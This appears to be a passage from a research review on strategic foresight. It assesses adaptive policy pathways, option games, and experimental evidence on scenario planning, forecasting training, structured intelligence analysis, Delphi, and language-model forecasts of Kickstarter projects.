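A trigger governs one action. In 2013, Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues, who work on water management in the Netherlands, extended the idea to sequences of actions in a method they call dynamic adaptive policy pathways. For each action, planners work out the conditions under which it would stop meeting its goal. A sea wall, for example, might be high enough until the sea has risen by half a metre. Planners then draw a map, similar to an underground railway map, of the actions that could take over at each of these points. The map shows which early choices leave many later options open and which leave none.

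The limit is a condition rather than a date, so planners can agree on it even if they disagree about how fast the sea will rise. They need forecasts only to estimate when the limit will be reached. To decide when to start the next action, they still have to count back from that date by the time the action takes.

The hospital's building decision would work the same way. Suppose refurbished wards can cope until ward days are 5% above today's level, and the first stage of a new wing takes four years to build. If ward days grow by 1% of today's level a year, the network has to start building when they are 1% above today's level. If they grow by 2% a year, the wards will be full in two and a half years, so it is already too late to finish the first stage in time. A pathway therefore depends on forecasts of how fast conditions will change, even though its limits aren't tied to dates.

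London's flood defences are a well-known use of the approach. The Environment Agency's Thames Estuary 2100 plan, published in 2012, ties decisions about the Thames Barrier and the river walls to measured changes such as sea level, and is reviewed regularly. After the first full review, in 2023, the agency moved the deadline for raising the defences upstream of the barrier from 2065 to 2050. It also aims to decide by 2040 how to replace or upgrade the barrier for the long term, and to have the replacement or upgrade in place by 2070.

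This shows that a public body can keep such a plan going for a decade and change its timing when the evidence changes. It doesn't show that the plan has saved money or prevented floods, since the expensive decisions are still to come. Sea level also suits this kind of planning unusually well, because it changes slowly and people have measured it for a long time. The number of patients treated at home could double in a year after one insurer's announcement, which would leave less time to change lines.

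### Options and rivals

A pathway works well when the only threat is the sea, but in business a rival may take the opportunity while a firm waits. Smit and Moraitis (2026) address this with what they call option games, which combine scenarios with option theory and game theory. Option theory is used to value the freedom to wait, expand or abandon a project, and game theory to work out how rivals will respond to each other.

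Suppose a local home-nursing company is for sale at $10 million. It will be worth $24 million to the network if insurers agree within two years to pay the full rate and $4 million if they don't, and the chances are even. Buying now gives an expected gain of 0.5 × 24 + 0.5 × 4 − 10, or $4 million. Waiting two years and buying only if insurers agree to the full rate gives 0.5 × (24 − 10), or $7 million. The freedom to wait is therefore worth $3 million, ignoring interest and two years' profits. The network should be willing to pay the owner up to that amount for the right to buy at today's price in two years.

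Without such a contract, a rival hospital might buy the company first. If the chance of this is q, the expected gain from waiting is 7 × (1 − q) million dollars, which is less than the $4 million from buying now when q is above about 43%. The price would probably also rise once insurers announced that they would pay, which is another reason not to wait.

The calculation above adds a risk to option theory, but the decision is also a game, because the rival is making a similar calculation and its chance of buying depends on what it expects the network to do. A public commitment to home care might persuade the rival to stay out, a benefit of moving early that the calculation omits. Smit and Trigeorgis, whose earlier work also combines option theory and game theory, find in *Strategic NPV* that private information, uncertainty about the technology and what a firm learns from experience all affect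 whether to commit or hold off.

Chermack and colleagues describe two cases from Smit and Moraitis: the staged expansion of an airport with uncertain future traffic, and a mining company's strategy for buying other firms. To use the method, an analyst sets the scope, lists the players, trends and uncertainties, solves the game and then tests the assumptions. Both cases illustrate the method but do not test whether firms that use it make better investments. The results depend on guesses about the rival's costs and beliefs, which are often harder to estimate than the market. Smit and Moraitis recommend the method for industries with only a few competitors, such as mining and semiconductors. It would therefore suit a hospital network with one serious rival, but a network with a dozen would have trouble naming all the players and would probably do better with a trigger and a review date.

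## Experiments on scenario planning

Most of the evidence for scenario planning, like the option-games cases, consists of stories. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* describes a credit union whose only corporate sponsor was the energy company Enron. After considering scenarios in which they could no longer rely on Enron for growth, its managers reduced the credit union's dependence on Enron, and it survived Enron's collapse in 2001. Stories like this leave out the organisations that wrote scenarios and failed anyway.

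A fairer test compares people who have used scenarios with similar people who haven't, or at least compares the same people before and after using them. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, found only three experiments in the literature on whether scenario planning influences managers' judgement, all conducted on students. The first two seem to contradict each other.

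### Do scenarios make people more or less sure?

In *Multiple Scenario Development*, Schoemaker (1993) asked MBA students to estimate future quantities, including profit margins, market shares and the number of medals won at an upcoming Olympics. For each, they gave a best guess and a range that they were 90% sure would contain the true value. The students then worked through scenarios and answered again, and their ranges became wider.

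Wider ranges are probably an improvement, because people's ranges are usually too narrow. But a range can also be too wide to be useful, so wider ranges are weaker evidence of better judgement than ranges that contain the true value more often.

Kuhn and Sniezek (1996), in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, had 186 psychology undergraduates forecast quantities such as world population and Chicago's murder rate over the next fifty years. Some first read one scenario, some read two, and a control group read none. Students who read scenarios were more confident in their forecasts than the control group. Those who read two conflicting scenarios were no less confident than those who read one.

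Phadnis and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. First, Schoemaker had no control group, so he could only compare students with their own earlier answers. After thinking about a question for an hour, people may decide that their first range was too narrow, with or without scenarios. Second, Schoemaker's students knew more about their topics, because they had chosen some of them. A story about your own industry can contradict something you believed, but a student who knows nothing about murder in Chicago has no belief to contradict. For that student, any story is extra information, which tends to make people surer even if it doesn't help them.

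The two studies also measured different things. Confidence is how sure someone is that a forecast is right, while uncertainty is the range of outcomes they consider possible. Suppose a hospital planner expects home care to reach 15% of inpatient days, with a range of 10–20%. After reading two scenarios, she might widen the range to 5–40% and still feel surer of her 15%, because she now knows the arguments on both sides. Kuhn and Sniezek measured confidence and uncertainty separately. They found that confidence rose in every group that read a scenario, while the number and type of scenarios affected uncertainty. So the two experiments may disagree less than their main findings suggest.

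Schoemaker thought that scenarios work by using one bias to offset another. Overconfidence makes people's ranges too narrow, and the conjunction error widens them by making the extreme outcome in a story seem too likely. If he is right, the size of the correction in a workshop depends on how vivid the stories are, and nothing ensures that it matches how uncertain the future is. In Tetlock's experiments, the same kind of inflation pushed the total of experts' probabilities well above 100%.

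### Framing bias and self-rated decisions

The third experiment has the strongest design of the three. In 2013 Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf randomly assigned graduate management students to a full scenario process, part of one, or a control group that did neither. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the groups differed much to begin with.

Meissner and Wulf found that using scenarios reduced framing bias and that the students rated their own decisions more highly. Framing bias is the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently, such as when a surgeon says that 90% of patients survive an operation rather than that 10% die. A choice shouldn't depend on the wording, so reducing framing bias improves judgement in the sense of making beliefs more coherent.

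The self-ratings are much weaker evidence. Students who have just put effort into a structured process have every reason to think that it helped.

Derbyshire and colleagues defended experiments in foresight research in 2023, but they doubt that the results carry over to companies. The participants were students rather than executives, and the task may have left out the many interacting factors that make real strategic decisions hard. They have the same doubts about Schoemaker's experiments, in which he didn't assign students at random.

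### Field studies at American transport agencies

Phadnis and colleagues tested scenarios on professionals who make long-range decisions. They had written four scenarios with the two-axis method for Future Freight Flows, a project on America's freight infrastructure, and ran one-day workshops at a state transport department, an ocean port and a federal transport agency. Each host invited people whose knowledge it wanted, such as heads of haulage firms, transport executives and government planners, and told them it would use their advice in its planning for the next 30 years.

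At the state department and the port, a workshop went as follows.

1. Two to five days beforehand, each expert filled in a questionnaire on about 15 possible investments, such as highways and rail lines. They said whether the agency should make each one, and how sure they were.
2. The researchers assigned each expert to one scenario by lot, keeping a similar mix of firms and agencies in each group. The expert read that scenario at home.
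3. On the day, each group watched a video about its scenario and discussed what it would mean for the region. Members then used poker chips to divide 100 points among the investments and to veto between one and three as wasteful.
4. The experts filled in the questionnaire again.
5. After lunch they watched the videos for all the scenarios, compared the groups' votes and filled in the questionnaire a third time.

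There was no control group, because the agencies wanted advice from everyone they had invited.

At the port, average confidence was 0.811 before the workshop and 0.814 after the experts had seen all the scenarios, on a scale where 0.5 is a coin toss and 1 is certainty. Confidence hardly changed at the state department either. These results match neither Schoemaker's nor Kuhn and Sniezek's.

Yet about 70% of the individual judgements at the port and 55% of those at the state department changed. Experts changed their recommendation, their confidence in it, or both. The average stayed the same because increases and decreases in confidence cancelled out.

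Without a control group, we can't know how many of these changes the scenarios caused. Few people will give identical answers to the same 15 questions twice in a week. The port's questionnaire had seven levels of confidence and the state department's had four, which may partly explain why more judgements changed at the port. The researchers could have measured how often answers change without scenarios by asking the experts to fill in the questionnaire twice before the workshop.

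The direction of the changes is more informative. After the experts at the port had worked with a single scenario, 47% of the judgements they changed had become more favourable to the investment. The figure was 63% for investments the group had found useful in its scenario and 31% for those it had found wasteful. Part of this pattern follows from the method, because the experts' own votes determined which investments counted as useful or wasteful.

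Phadnis and colleagues suggest that a scenario helps experts think of new reasons for or against an investment. They may be right, but the result also points to a risk. The questionnaire asked what the agency should do over the next 30 years, whichever future occurred, and the scenarios were assigned at random. An expert who came to favour a rail line because she was given the scenario in which rail does well had learned little about how probable that scenario was. Workshop organisers should therefore show people all the scenarios before asking what they recommend.

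Experts changed their most confident judgements least. At the state department, 36% of the judgements experts held with the highest confidence changed after one scenario, compared with about 70% at each lower level of confidence. At the port, 37% of the most confident judgements changed, compared with 71% overall. These judgements had fewer ways to change, because someone who is already certain can't become any surer. But the experts may also have discounted a scenario that contradicted them, in which case scenarios do least for the people who may need them most.

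The third workshop, at the federal agency, tested whether scenarios make people prefer flexibility. For each of 13 kinds of infrastructure, such as border crossings and ports, 27 experts chose among four ways of investing. The least flexible was to build specific projects, and the most flexible was to set money aside for that kind of infrastructure and decide later how to spend it.

| Option | Before the workshop | After all the scenarios |
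|---|---|---|
| 1 (specific projects, least flexible) | 65% | 50% |
| 2 | 15% | 15% |
| 3 | 12% | 23% |
| 4 (money set aside, most flexible) | 7% | 11% |

The shift away from specific projects is the clearest effect in the three studies. Phadnis and colleagues report that chance would produce it less than one time in a thousand, but their test treats the 351 recommendations as independent when they came from only 27 people, so the evidence is weaker than they report. The questionnaire also identified which options were more flexible. After a day spent on how uncertain the future is, some experts may have thought flexibility was the right answer to give, though their replies were anonymous.

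Half of the recommendations were still for specific projects, possibly because American roads and bridges were in such poor condition that the experts thought they would need work in any future.

All three workshops changed the experts' judgement, but the researchers had no measure of which choice was right, so the workshops don't show that their judgement improved. Flexibility is valuable when the future is uncertain, but it can also delay a road everyone needs by five years. The researchers also point out that the experts didn't have to answer for their recommendations and used the scenarios only once, whereas a company like Shell uses them continually.

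### Best and worst cases in demand forecasting

Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019), in *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, gave 68 business students charts of invented demand for six phones and tablets over the past 20 weeks. Demand varied at random around 125 units with no trend, so the researchers knew that the best forecast for week 21 was 125 for every product and could check the students' answers against it. The students made a forecast for each product, gave the probability that demand would fall within 5% of their forecast, and decided how many units to make, up to 750 in total.

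The researchers randomly assigned the students to three groups. One group saw only the charts. The other two also read a pair of short scenarios for each product, one optimistic and one pessimistic. For one phone, the optimistic scenario described favourable reviews and the pessimistic one described a dispute with a supplier that could stop production. One of these two groups read mildly worded scenarios and the other read strongly worded ones.

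| Group | Average forecast error | Average chance of meeting all demand for a product | Expected total sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charts only | 16.9 units | 44.9% | 665 units |
| Charts and mild scenarios | 24.3 units | 42.2% | 628 units |
| Charts and strong scenarios | 23.4 units | 42.6% | 643 units |

Forecast errors were about 40% larger with scenarios than without them, and the production decisions were worse too. Forecasting software given only the charts had an average error of 10.7 units. Making 125 of each product would have given a 50% chance of meeting demand and expected sales of 696 units, which is better than the average student did in any group.

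The scenarios didn't reduce overconfidence either. In 402 of 408 answers, the students gave a probability that implied demand varied less than it did, and the bias was about the same in all three groups.

Goodwin and colleagues conclude that a balanced pair of scenarios made forecasts worse because students paid attention to the one that matched the latest movement in demand and discounted the other. People who extend a chart by eye already tend to give too much weight to the latest point. With the steadier products, students who saw only the charts raised their forecast by about 1.1 units for every unit by which last week's demand had been above average, while those with scenarios raised it by about 1.5. On this explanation, if sales had just gone up, the good reviews seemed to explain the rise, and students took a random change for a trend. The researchers inferred this from the forecasts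 and didn't observe how the students used the texts.

The students themselves thought the scenarios had helped, rating their usefulness for making forecasts at 4.4 (mild) and 4.3 (strong) out of 5. This is a good reason to give little weight to self-ratings, including those that Meissner and Wulf collected.

The experiment is direct evidence that scenarios can worsen judgement, but it tested something narrower than scenario planning. The stories contained no real information about demand, so they were bound to mislead students who took them seriously, whereas a company's planners would be foolish to ignore a real dispute with a supplier. The students also worked alone, forecast only one week ahead, and used scenarios that someone else had written. Goodwin and colleagues cite research in which people who wrote their own scenarios were less overconfident, and they suggest having separate groups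 work on the optimistic and pessimistic cases so that neither gets ignored.

Other experiments with supplied scenarios had similar results. In 1987 Steven Schnaars and Martin Topol gave people sales figures along with optimistic, pessimistic and middle-ground scenarios. The scenarios made people more confident in their forecasts but did not make the forecasts more accurate. *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* reports two experiments in which people forecast product demand or a stock market index on the assumption that a best or worst case would come true. Their forecast for one case changed if they had also read the other, because they judged each scenario by contrast with its opposite. It should not have changed, since the two scenarios describe different worlds. A planning team that considers an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario together may therefore get different numbers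 from one that considers them separately.

### Asking for surprising outcomes

Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of the word "plausible" in scenario planning in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*. In a common version of the intuitive logics method, a team takes each cluster of related drivers and names the two most extreme outcomes that are still plausible. Practitioners prefer "plausible" to "probable" because they think it pushes people further from business as usual.

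The researchers recruited 264 people online, all with a university degree or equivalent. In September 2021 the participants looked at diagrams of what drives Covid-19 deaths in England and house prices in the United Kingdom, along with the current figures. Some diagrams were simple and others more complex. Participants then gave a high and a low value for a date six or twelve months ahead. One group had to give "surprising" values, another "plausible" values and a third "probable" ones.

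| Average gap between high and low values | "Surprising" | "Plausible" | "Probable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| House prices, simple diagram | £174,000 | £100,000 | £66,000 |
| House prices, complex diagram | £213,000 | £83,000 | £85,000 |
| Monthly Covid-19 deaths, simple diagram | 39,900 | 4,000 | 5,100 |
| Monthly Covid-19 deaths, complex diagram | 10,100 | 10,700 | 5,200 |

For house prices, "surprising" produced clearly wider ranges than "plausible" or "probable". The result for deaths is less certain. With the complex diagram, "surprising" did no better than "plausible", and its large average with the simple diagram probably comes from a few enormous answers, because the spread of the answers was about three times the average. "Plausible" and "probable" led to similar ranges overall, although "plausible" produced slightly wider ones for house prices.

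Derbyshire and colleagues conclude that asking for "plausible" outcomes does little to stretch people's thinking and that facilitators should ask for surprising ones instead. The advice is easy to follow, but we would expect people to give more extreme numbers when asked for surprising ones. The researchers also compared only how wide the ranges were, not whether the actual deaths and house prices in 2022 fell inside them. A range that includes 40,000 deaths a month may help a health service prepare for a disaster or lead it to waste money, depending on how likely the disaster is.

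### Can a laboratory test a scenario process?

The management scholar Henry Mintzberg objected to laboratory studies of strategy in 1977. He argued that organisations behave as they do because their surroundings are complex and changing, and that a simplified laboratory task removes those features. The objection seems especially strong for scenario planning, because executives in a real exercise may argue for days about their own company, with their budgets and careers at stake. Any benefit may come from the whole process, so an experiment on one step could miss it.

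Derbyshire and colleagues agree that scenario planning as a whole may do more than its parts, but argue that the parts are still worth testing. They compare it with medicine, where a patient may recover best with both a drug and social support, but doctors can still test each separately and then test whether the combination does better than either. They also recommend combining experiments with studies of real organisations, as Pino Audia, Edwin Locke and Ken Smith did in 2000. Their study of company records suggested that successful firms cling to old strategies after their industry has changed. They then gave two groups of people the same task, telling one that the organisation had done well and the other that it had done badly. The people told that it had done well were less willing to change course, which showed that past success can cause the pattern seen in the company records.

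In the second part of their reply, they argue that direct replication, which repeats an experiment exactly, is rarely realistic for scenario planning because the method has more than twenty variants and the companies that use it all differ. A conceptual replication tests the same idea with different methods or people. If the idea is right, the effect should appear in most of these tests.

This is sensible, but it makes it hard to say when an idea has failed. Derbyshire and colleagues accept that a conceptual replication can never count as a failure to replicate, since a different result could always come from the different method. Yet they also treat the transport workshops, and an unsuccessful experiment of their own, as evidence against Schoemaker's explanation that scenarios work through the conjunction error. The workshops are poor evidence on that point because Phadnis and colleagues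 asked experts how sure they were about a recommendation and never asked them for a range, so they couldn't have seen ranges widen.

Schoemaker objected in a published comment that the critics had misreported the workshops as finding the opposite of his results. Derbyshire and colleagues replied that they had written only that the workshops "did not replicate" his findings, but conceded that his 1993 experiments hadn't tested his explanation directly. Thirty years after he proposed it, researchers still disagree about which studies count as a test of it.

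Even people who want more experiments disagree about what experiments can achieve. Ahti Salo, another commentator, warned that researchers might stage scenario exercises that nobody needs, just to have something to measure. He added that the number of participants required grows quickly once researchers test which kinds of scenario work in which kinds of organisation. Derbyshire and colleagues estimated in their 2025 paper that a full test of the whole process would take several hundred knowledgeable people in matched teams, all working for days on a question that matters equally to each of them. A single company can't just split its executives into two groups, because the groups would talk to each other.

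A cheaper way to get a control group is to stagger the workshops. A transport department with offices in 20 districts could draw lots to decide which ten hold theirs in the spring and which in the autumn. Everyone would fill in the questionnaire before and after the spring workshops, and the autumn districts would show how much people's answers change when they haven't seen any scenarios. Nobody would miss the workshop, and few participants would have reason to discuss it with people in other districts. If some questions were about things that will be known within two or three years, such as freight volumes, the researchers could also score the answers for accuracy.

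Research in the field hasn't moved far toward controlled experiments. In their introduction to a 2026 special issue, Chermack and colleagues write that scenario planning has "proven advantages" for strategy, learning and decision-making. Schoemaker and Phadnis are among the co-authors, though in 2014 Phadnis and his colleagues called evidence of its effect on managers' thinking "almost nonexistent". None of the four articles in the issue is a controlled experiment.

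## Experiments on other structured methods and on forecasting training

Outside scenario planning, researchers have run controlled experiments on structured methods whose output they could score. Volunteers have forecast real events, and intelligence analysts have worked on puzzles with a known answer. Some of the methods made people more accurate and some did not.

### The Good Judgment Project's training

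The forecasts that Friedman and colleagues rounded came from a tournament in which five university teams competed to forecast world events. One team, the Good Judgment Project, ran randomised experiments on its volunteers. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports the first two years.

The team randomly assigned 1,593 volunteers to scenario training, probability training or no training. It also had some volunteers forecast alone, some forecast alone but see the spread of other people's forecasts, and some discuss the questions in online teams of up to 25. The questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012, stayed open for 102 days on average, and volunteers could revise their forecasts until a question closed.

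Each training module took about 45 minutes. The scenario module taught people to imagine new futures, question their assumptions, identify the main causes, and consider a best and a worst case. It also warned them not to predict too much change or let their probabilities add up to more than 100%, as Tetlock's earlier scenario exercises had led experts on Canada to do. The module was similar to the training that intelligence agencies already used, and much shorter than a scenario workshop.

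The probability module taught people to begin with a base rate from a comparison class of similar past cases. It also taught them to average estimates from polls, models and expert panels, extend past trends with care, and watch for overconfidence.

The tournament's Brier scores add up the squared errors for every possible outcome, so on a yes-or-no question they are twice as large as the Brier scores in earlier sections. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.5. The table gives average first-year scores for forecasts made in the middle two weeks of the time a question was open.

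| | No training | Scenario training | Probability training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Alone, but seeing others' forecasts | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| Working in a team | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

By this stage scenario training made almost no difference. It had helped mainly in a question's first week, when it improved teams' average score from 0.42 to 0.36. Over the whole year, both kinds of training beat no training, and probability training beat scenario training (p = 0.026). The gains were modest. Improving from 0.40 to 0.36 is like always giving the outcome that occurs a 58% probability instead of 55%.

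Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, followed the training for four years and got a different result for the first year. They found that the probability and scenario modules worked equally well, with an average score of 0.38 for each and 0.42 for no training. They counted only the 384 people who had answered more than 30 questions, apparently all working alone. Whether probability training beat scenario training therefore depends on who is counted. The two can also be compared for only one year, because the team merged the modules afterwards.

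| Year | No training | Training | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.38 (either module) | 10–11% |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

Leaving out less active people could exaggerate these gains if training drove away the less committed. In the first year, 152 untrained people passed the activity cut-off, compared with 119 and 113 in the two trained groups, and trained people answered fewer questions. But Mellers and colleagues also found a gain without the cut-off, so the cut-off can't fully explain the gains.

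The effect of less than an hour of training lasted for a forecasting season of eight to ten months. Volunteers could reread the material during that time, and the team revised it from year to year, so the results don't show how long the effect of a single lesson would last.

By the third year the team was teaching a longer list of principles. Six were about reasoning, such as using comparison classes, updating forecasts and reviewing past mistakes. Four were about politics, such as knowing who holds power. The principle closest to scenario thinking was a reminder to consider wildcards.

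In the fourth year, when trained forecasters explained a forecast, they could tick the principles they had used. Comparison classes were the only principle clearly linked to better accuracy, and the four political principles together made no difference. This is weaker evidence than the randomised comparison, because forecasters decided when to use each principle and reported it themselves. Comparison classes may also be easiest to find for events that are easy to forecast.

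A sound forecasting method can still do worse on a single question, so only a long run of questions can show which group forecasts better. In 2011 the volunteers had to forecast whether a confrontation involving government forces would kill a civilian in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters began at about 20%, in line with the base rate, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, and the question resolved as "yes". Trained teams scored worse (1.44) than untrained people working alone (1.31).

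### Practice, feedback and superforecasters

All the volunteers could see their own scores and a leaderboard, so the tournament had no comparison group without feedback. Experience alone seems to have made little difference. In the second year, untrained volunteers who had taken part before scored 0.39, the same as untrained newcomers, and in the third year they scored 0.36 against the newcomers' 0.33. People who updated each forecast more often were more accurate, but that may be because they were more diligent.

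At the end of the first year, the researchers picked out the 60 best forecasters, the top 2%, and put them in five teams of their own. In the middle weeks of questions in the second year, these "superforecasters" scored 0.19, while trained people in ordinary teams scored 0.28. This shows that their first-year success was not just luck, but not how much they gained from working with each other, because none of the 60 worked alone for comparison.

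### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Richards Heuer of the CIA designed the analysis of competing hypotheses to stop analysts from looking only for evidence that supports their favourite explanation. The analyst draws a matrix with the rival hypotheses in columns and the evidence in rows, and rates each piece of evidence against each hypothesis from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent). The analyst adds up only the negative ratings, and the hypothesis with the least evidence against it counts as the most likely.

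Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, point out that this rule ignores supporting evidence. Suppose the hospital's planners have five pieces of evidence. Four strongly support the hypothesis that home care will spread and one strongly contradicts it, so the hypothesis scores −2. The rival hypothesis, that nothing will change, gets four neutral ratings and one of −1, so it wins even though no evidence supports it. The method also has no step for base rates.

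American and British intelligence agencies nevertheless recommend the method. In its manual for analysts, the US government calls it highly effective without citing any evidence.

Mandel and colleagues tested it on 50 British intelligence analysts. They randomly chose half to learn the method in a half-day course and then use it, while the other half worked however they liked. The analysts had to judge which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population (5%, 20%, 30% and 45%) and what share of each tribe had each of 12 features, such as speaking a certain language. If the features are independent, the correct probabilities are 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%.

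Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, then examined the same analysts' written work to see how they had reached their answers. The table combines the two studies. "Error" is the average gap between an analyst's probabilities and the correct ones.

| | Used the method | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Error | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Average total of the four probabilities | 177% | 154% |
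| Took account of the tribes' population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Picked the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

The difference in error could be due to chance. The margin of error runs from 0.02 in the method's favour to 0.11 against it, so on this task the method helped very little at best.

The method did change how the analysts worked. Those who used it were much better at judging which features were informative, and 15 of the 25 checked how far their conclusion depended on a few pieces of evidence, compared with one in the other group. But users who judged the features well were no more accurate than users who judged them badly. Only five of the 25 followed the rule of counting just the evidence against each hypothesis, and nine reached a final conclusion that didn't match their own matrix. The experiment therefore tested the method as analysts use it after a short course. Better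 training in the counting rule would teach analysts to ignore more of the evidence, which weakens the argument that better training would help.

Someone who ignored all 12 features and wrote down only the base rates, the tribes' population shares, would have had an error of about 0.095, less than half that of either group. They would still have named the wrong tribe as most likely, because picking the right one required both the shares and the features.

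Mandel and colleagues also corrected the analysts' answers afterwards, adjusting each analyst's probabilities by the smallest amount that made them add up to 100%. For example, 20%, 30%, 40% and 30% became 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%. This cut the average error for all 50 analysts from 0.23 to 0.15. Averaging their adjusted answers cut it to 0.09, a total reduction of 61%. Unlike Tetlock's experts on Canada, these analysts had no earlier, coherent estimates to go back to, so adjusting the numbers was reasonable.

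The 61% overstates how well the procedure works. Answering 25% for every tribe would have given an error of 0.135, so anything that pulls answers towards 25% does well on this puzzle. Averaging also cut the error of randomly generated answers by a similar amount. But averaging many analysts' answers ranked the four tribes more accurately than averaging a few, which didn't happen with random answers, so the analysts evidently had some knowledge that averaging brought out.

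Evidence in real intelligence work rarely comes with exact percentages. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, gave 227 Canadian graduates cases with vaguer evidence, such as a background check that called something "likely" and informants of varying reliability. People who used the method made no more coherent judgements than people who didn't. The experiment couldn't measure accuracy because there was no clear standard for it. Karvetski and Mandel also describe an experiment in which averaged judgements were more accurate before people used the method than after, and a 2019 study by Whitesmith in which the method failed to reduce confirmation bias. Mandel co-authored all these studies except Whitesmith's, so more tests by other researchers would be useful.

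Structured techniques may have benefits other than accuracy. RAND's *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* reviewed a small sample of intelligence publications and found that the minority using them covered a broader range of possible outcomes than the rest. Analysts who choose to use a technique may be more thorough anyway, and RAND called for controlled experiments. Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026), in *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, argue for combining these techniques with forecasting methods. This would at least produce probabilities that could be scored.

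### Delphi, meetings and simple averages

Averaging several people's forecasts is the simplest group method. The averaged forecast always gets a Brier score at least as good as the forecasters' average score, and the more they disagree, the bigger the gain. Suppose one planner gives an event a 90% chance, another gives it 50%, and it happens. On the scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better, their scores are 0.01 and 0.25, an average of 0.13. The average of their forecasts is 70%, which scores 0.09. The averaged forecast can still score worse than the best forecaster, but people rarely know in advance who that will be.

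A meeting or a Delphi survey, which uses repeated questionnaires, is worth the trouble only if it is more accurate than a simple average of people's separate answers. *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, Gene Rowe and George Wright's 1999 review of the experiments, found Delphi more accurate than such an average in 12 studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. Delphi beat ordinary discussion groups in five studies and lost in one, with two ties. It had no consistent advantage over other structured group methods. Many of the experiments used students and simplified versions of Delphi, and these counts don't show how large the gains were.

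A later experiment by Andreas Graefe and J. Scott Armstrong (2011), *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets on an estimation task*, found smaller differences. It had 227 people estimate the answers to ten factual questions, and overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the four methods. Delphi matched the face-to-face meetings on eight questions and beat them on two, and it was also more accurate than a simple average of people's first estimates. Participants still preferred talking in person.

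The Good Judgment Project's closest equivalent to Delphi was a group whose members worked alone but could see other people's forecasts. They were more accurate than people who could not see others' forecasts, and members of teams were more accurate still. These results are averages of individual scores, which improve when people move towards a good group forecast, even if the group has learned nothing new. To test whether discussion is worthwhile, a researcher would have to compare the teams' combined forecasts with the average forecast of the same number of people working separately.

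The hospital's planners can average the probabilities they write down before a workshop. If the figure changes during the discussion, they can score both later.

### Language models and new ventures

Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, had language models and people forecast which of 30 American technology projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter would raise the most money. All 30 had launched after the models' training data ended, and the researchers published the forecasts before the results were known, so the forecasts could not benefit from hindsight, as they can in a back-test.

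The models, managers and investors all worked from the same summaries of about 500 words, which left out the product's name and how much it had raised so far. Between 31 October and 2 November 2025, each model compared every pair of the 30 projects twice, once in each order, making 870 comparisons, and the number of wins determined the ranking. A group of 346 American managers shared the same comparisons, making three each. Three investors who had finished or nearly finished MBA training each ranked all 30 projects on paper, on camera.

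The table compares the rankings with the money the projects raised. A rank correlation of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 means no relationship. The last column shows how much the forecaster's top five projects raised as a share of what the true top five raised.

| | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order | Share of top-five money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (best model) | 0.74 | 79% | Over 83% |
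| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| Managers combined | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Worst investor | 0.04 | 52% | Under 50% |
| Random choice | 0 | 50% | 19% |

The average model scored about 0.51, slightly better than the best investor. With only 30 projects, Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead over that investor had a 6% chance of arising by luck. Its lead over the managers was much clearer.

The managers ranked the projects poorly but still scored 85% in the last column because one project raised about $482,000, roughly two-fifths of what the top five raised together. Forecasters who left it out could capture at most about 60% of the money, while those who included it did well almost regardless of their other four picks. This is why every result was either above 83% or below 50%. Rank correlation may be the wrong measure for a board choosing one building, which would care about finding the best option.

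Csaszar and colleagues found that combining forecasts rarely helped. Pairing the best model with the best investor scored 0.67, below the model alone, and an average of all the models also fell short of the best one. They conclude that picking the single best model is better than averaging, but they knew which model was best only after the projects closed. A company choosing in advance would have had to guess, and some models with strong general records, including Claude models, ranked near the bottom. In a second test with 26 new projects, the models' ranking matched the first only moderately (a correlation of 0.54), so the best model in one test may not be the best in the next.

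The comparison provides little evidence about the best human forecasters, because the managers were paid a few dollars for three quick judgements each and the investors had no proven forecasting records. The task also resembled only one part of foresight. The models judged finished proposals whose results arrived within weeks, and they didn't have to find the signals, work out how they might interact or say when to act. Csaszar and colleagues accept that money raised on Kickstarter is an incomplete measure of a venture's success, and that longer horizons and competitors' reactions may be harder for models.

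The Forecasting Research Institute runs a tougher comparison, ForecastBench, a continuing test with questions about events that haven't happened yet. In October 2025 it reported that superforecasters were still ahead of AI models, with a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081 (on the scale from 0 to 1) against 0.101 for the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The institute projected from the models' rate of progress that they would draw level around November 2026, give or take a year. Developers have since released far stronger models, so the 2025 gap is a poor guide to how the two compare at the end of 2026.

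### Ingredients of accuracy in foresight protocols

The forecasting training that worked taught people to use base rates, which would also have prevented the analysts' errors in the tribe experiment, but foresight handbooks barely cover them. Neither the British scenario workshop nor UNDP's seven phases includes a step for asking how often similar changes have happened before.

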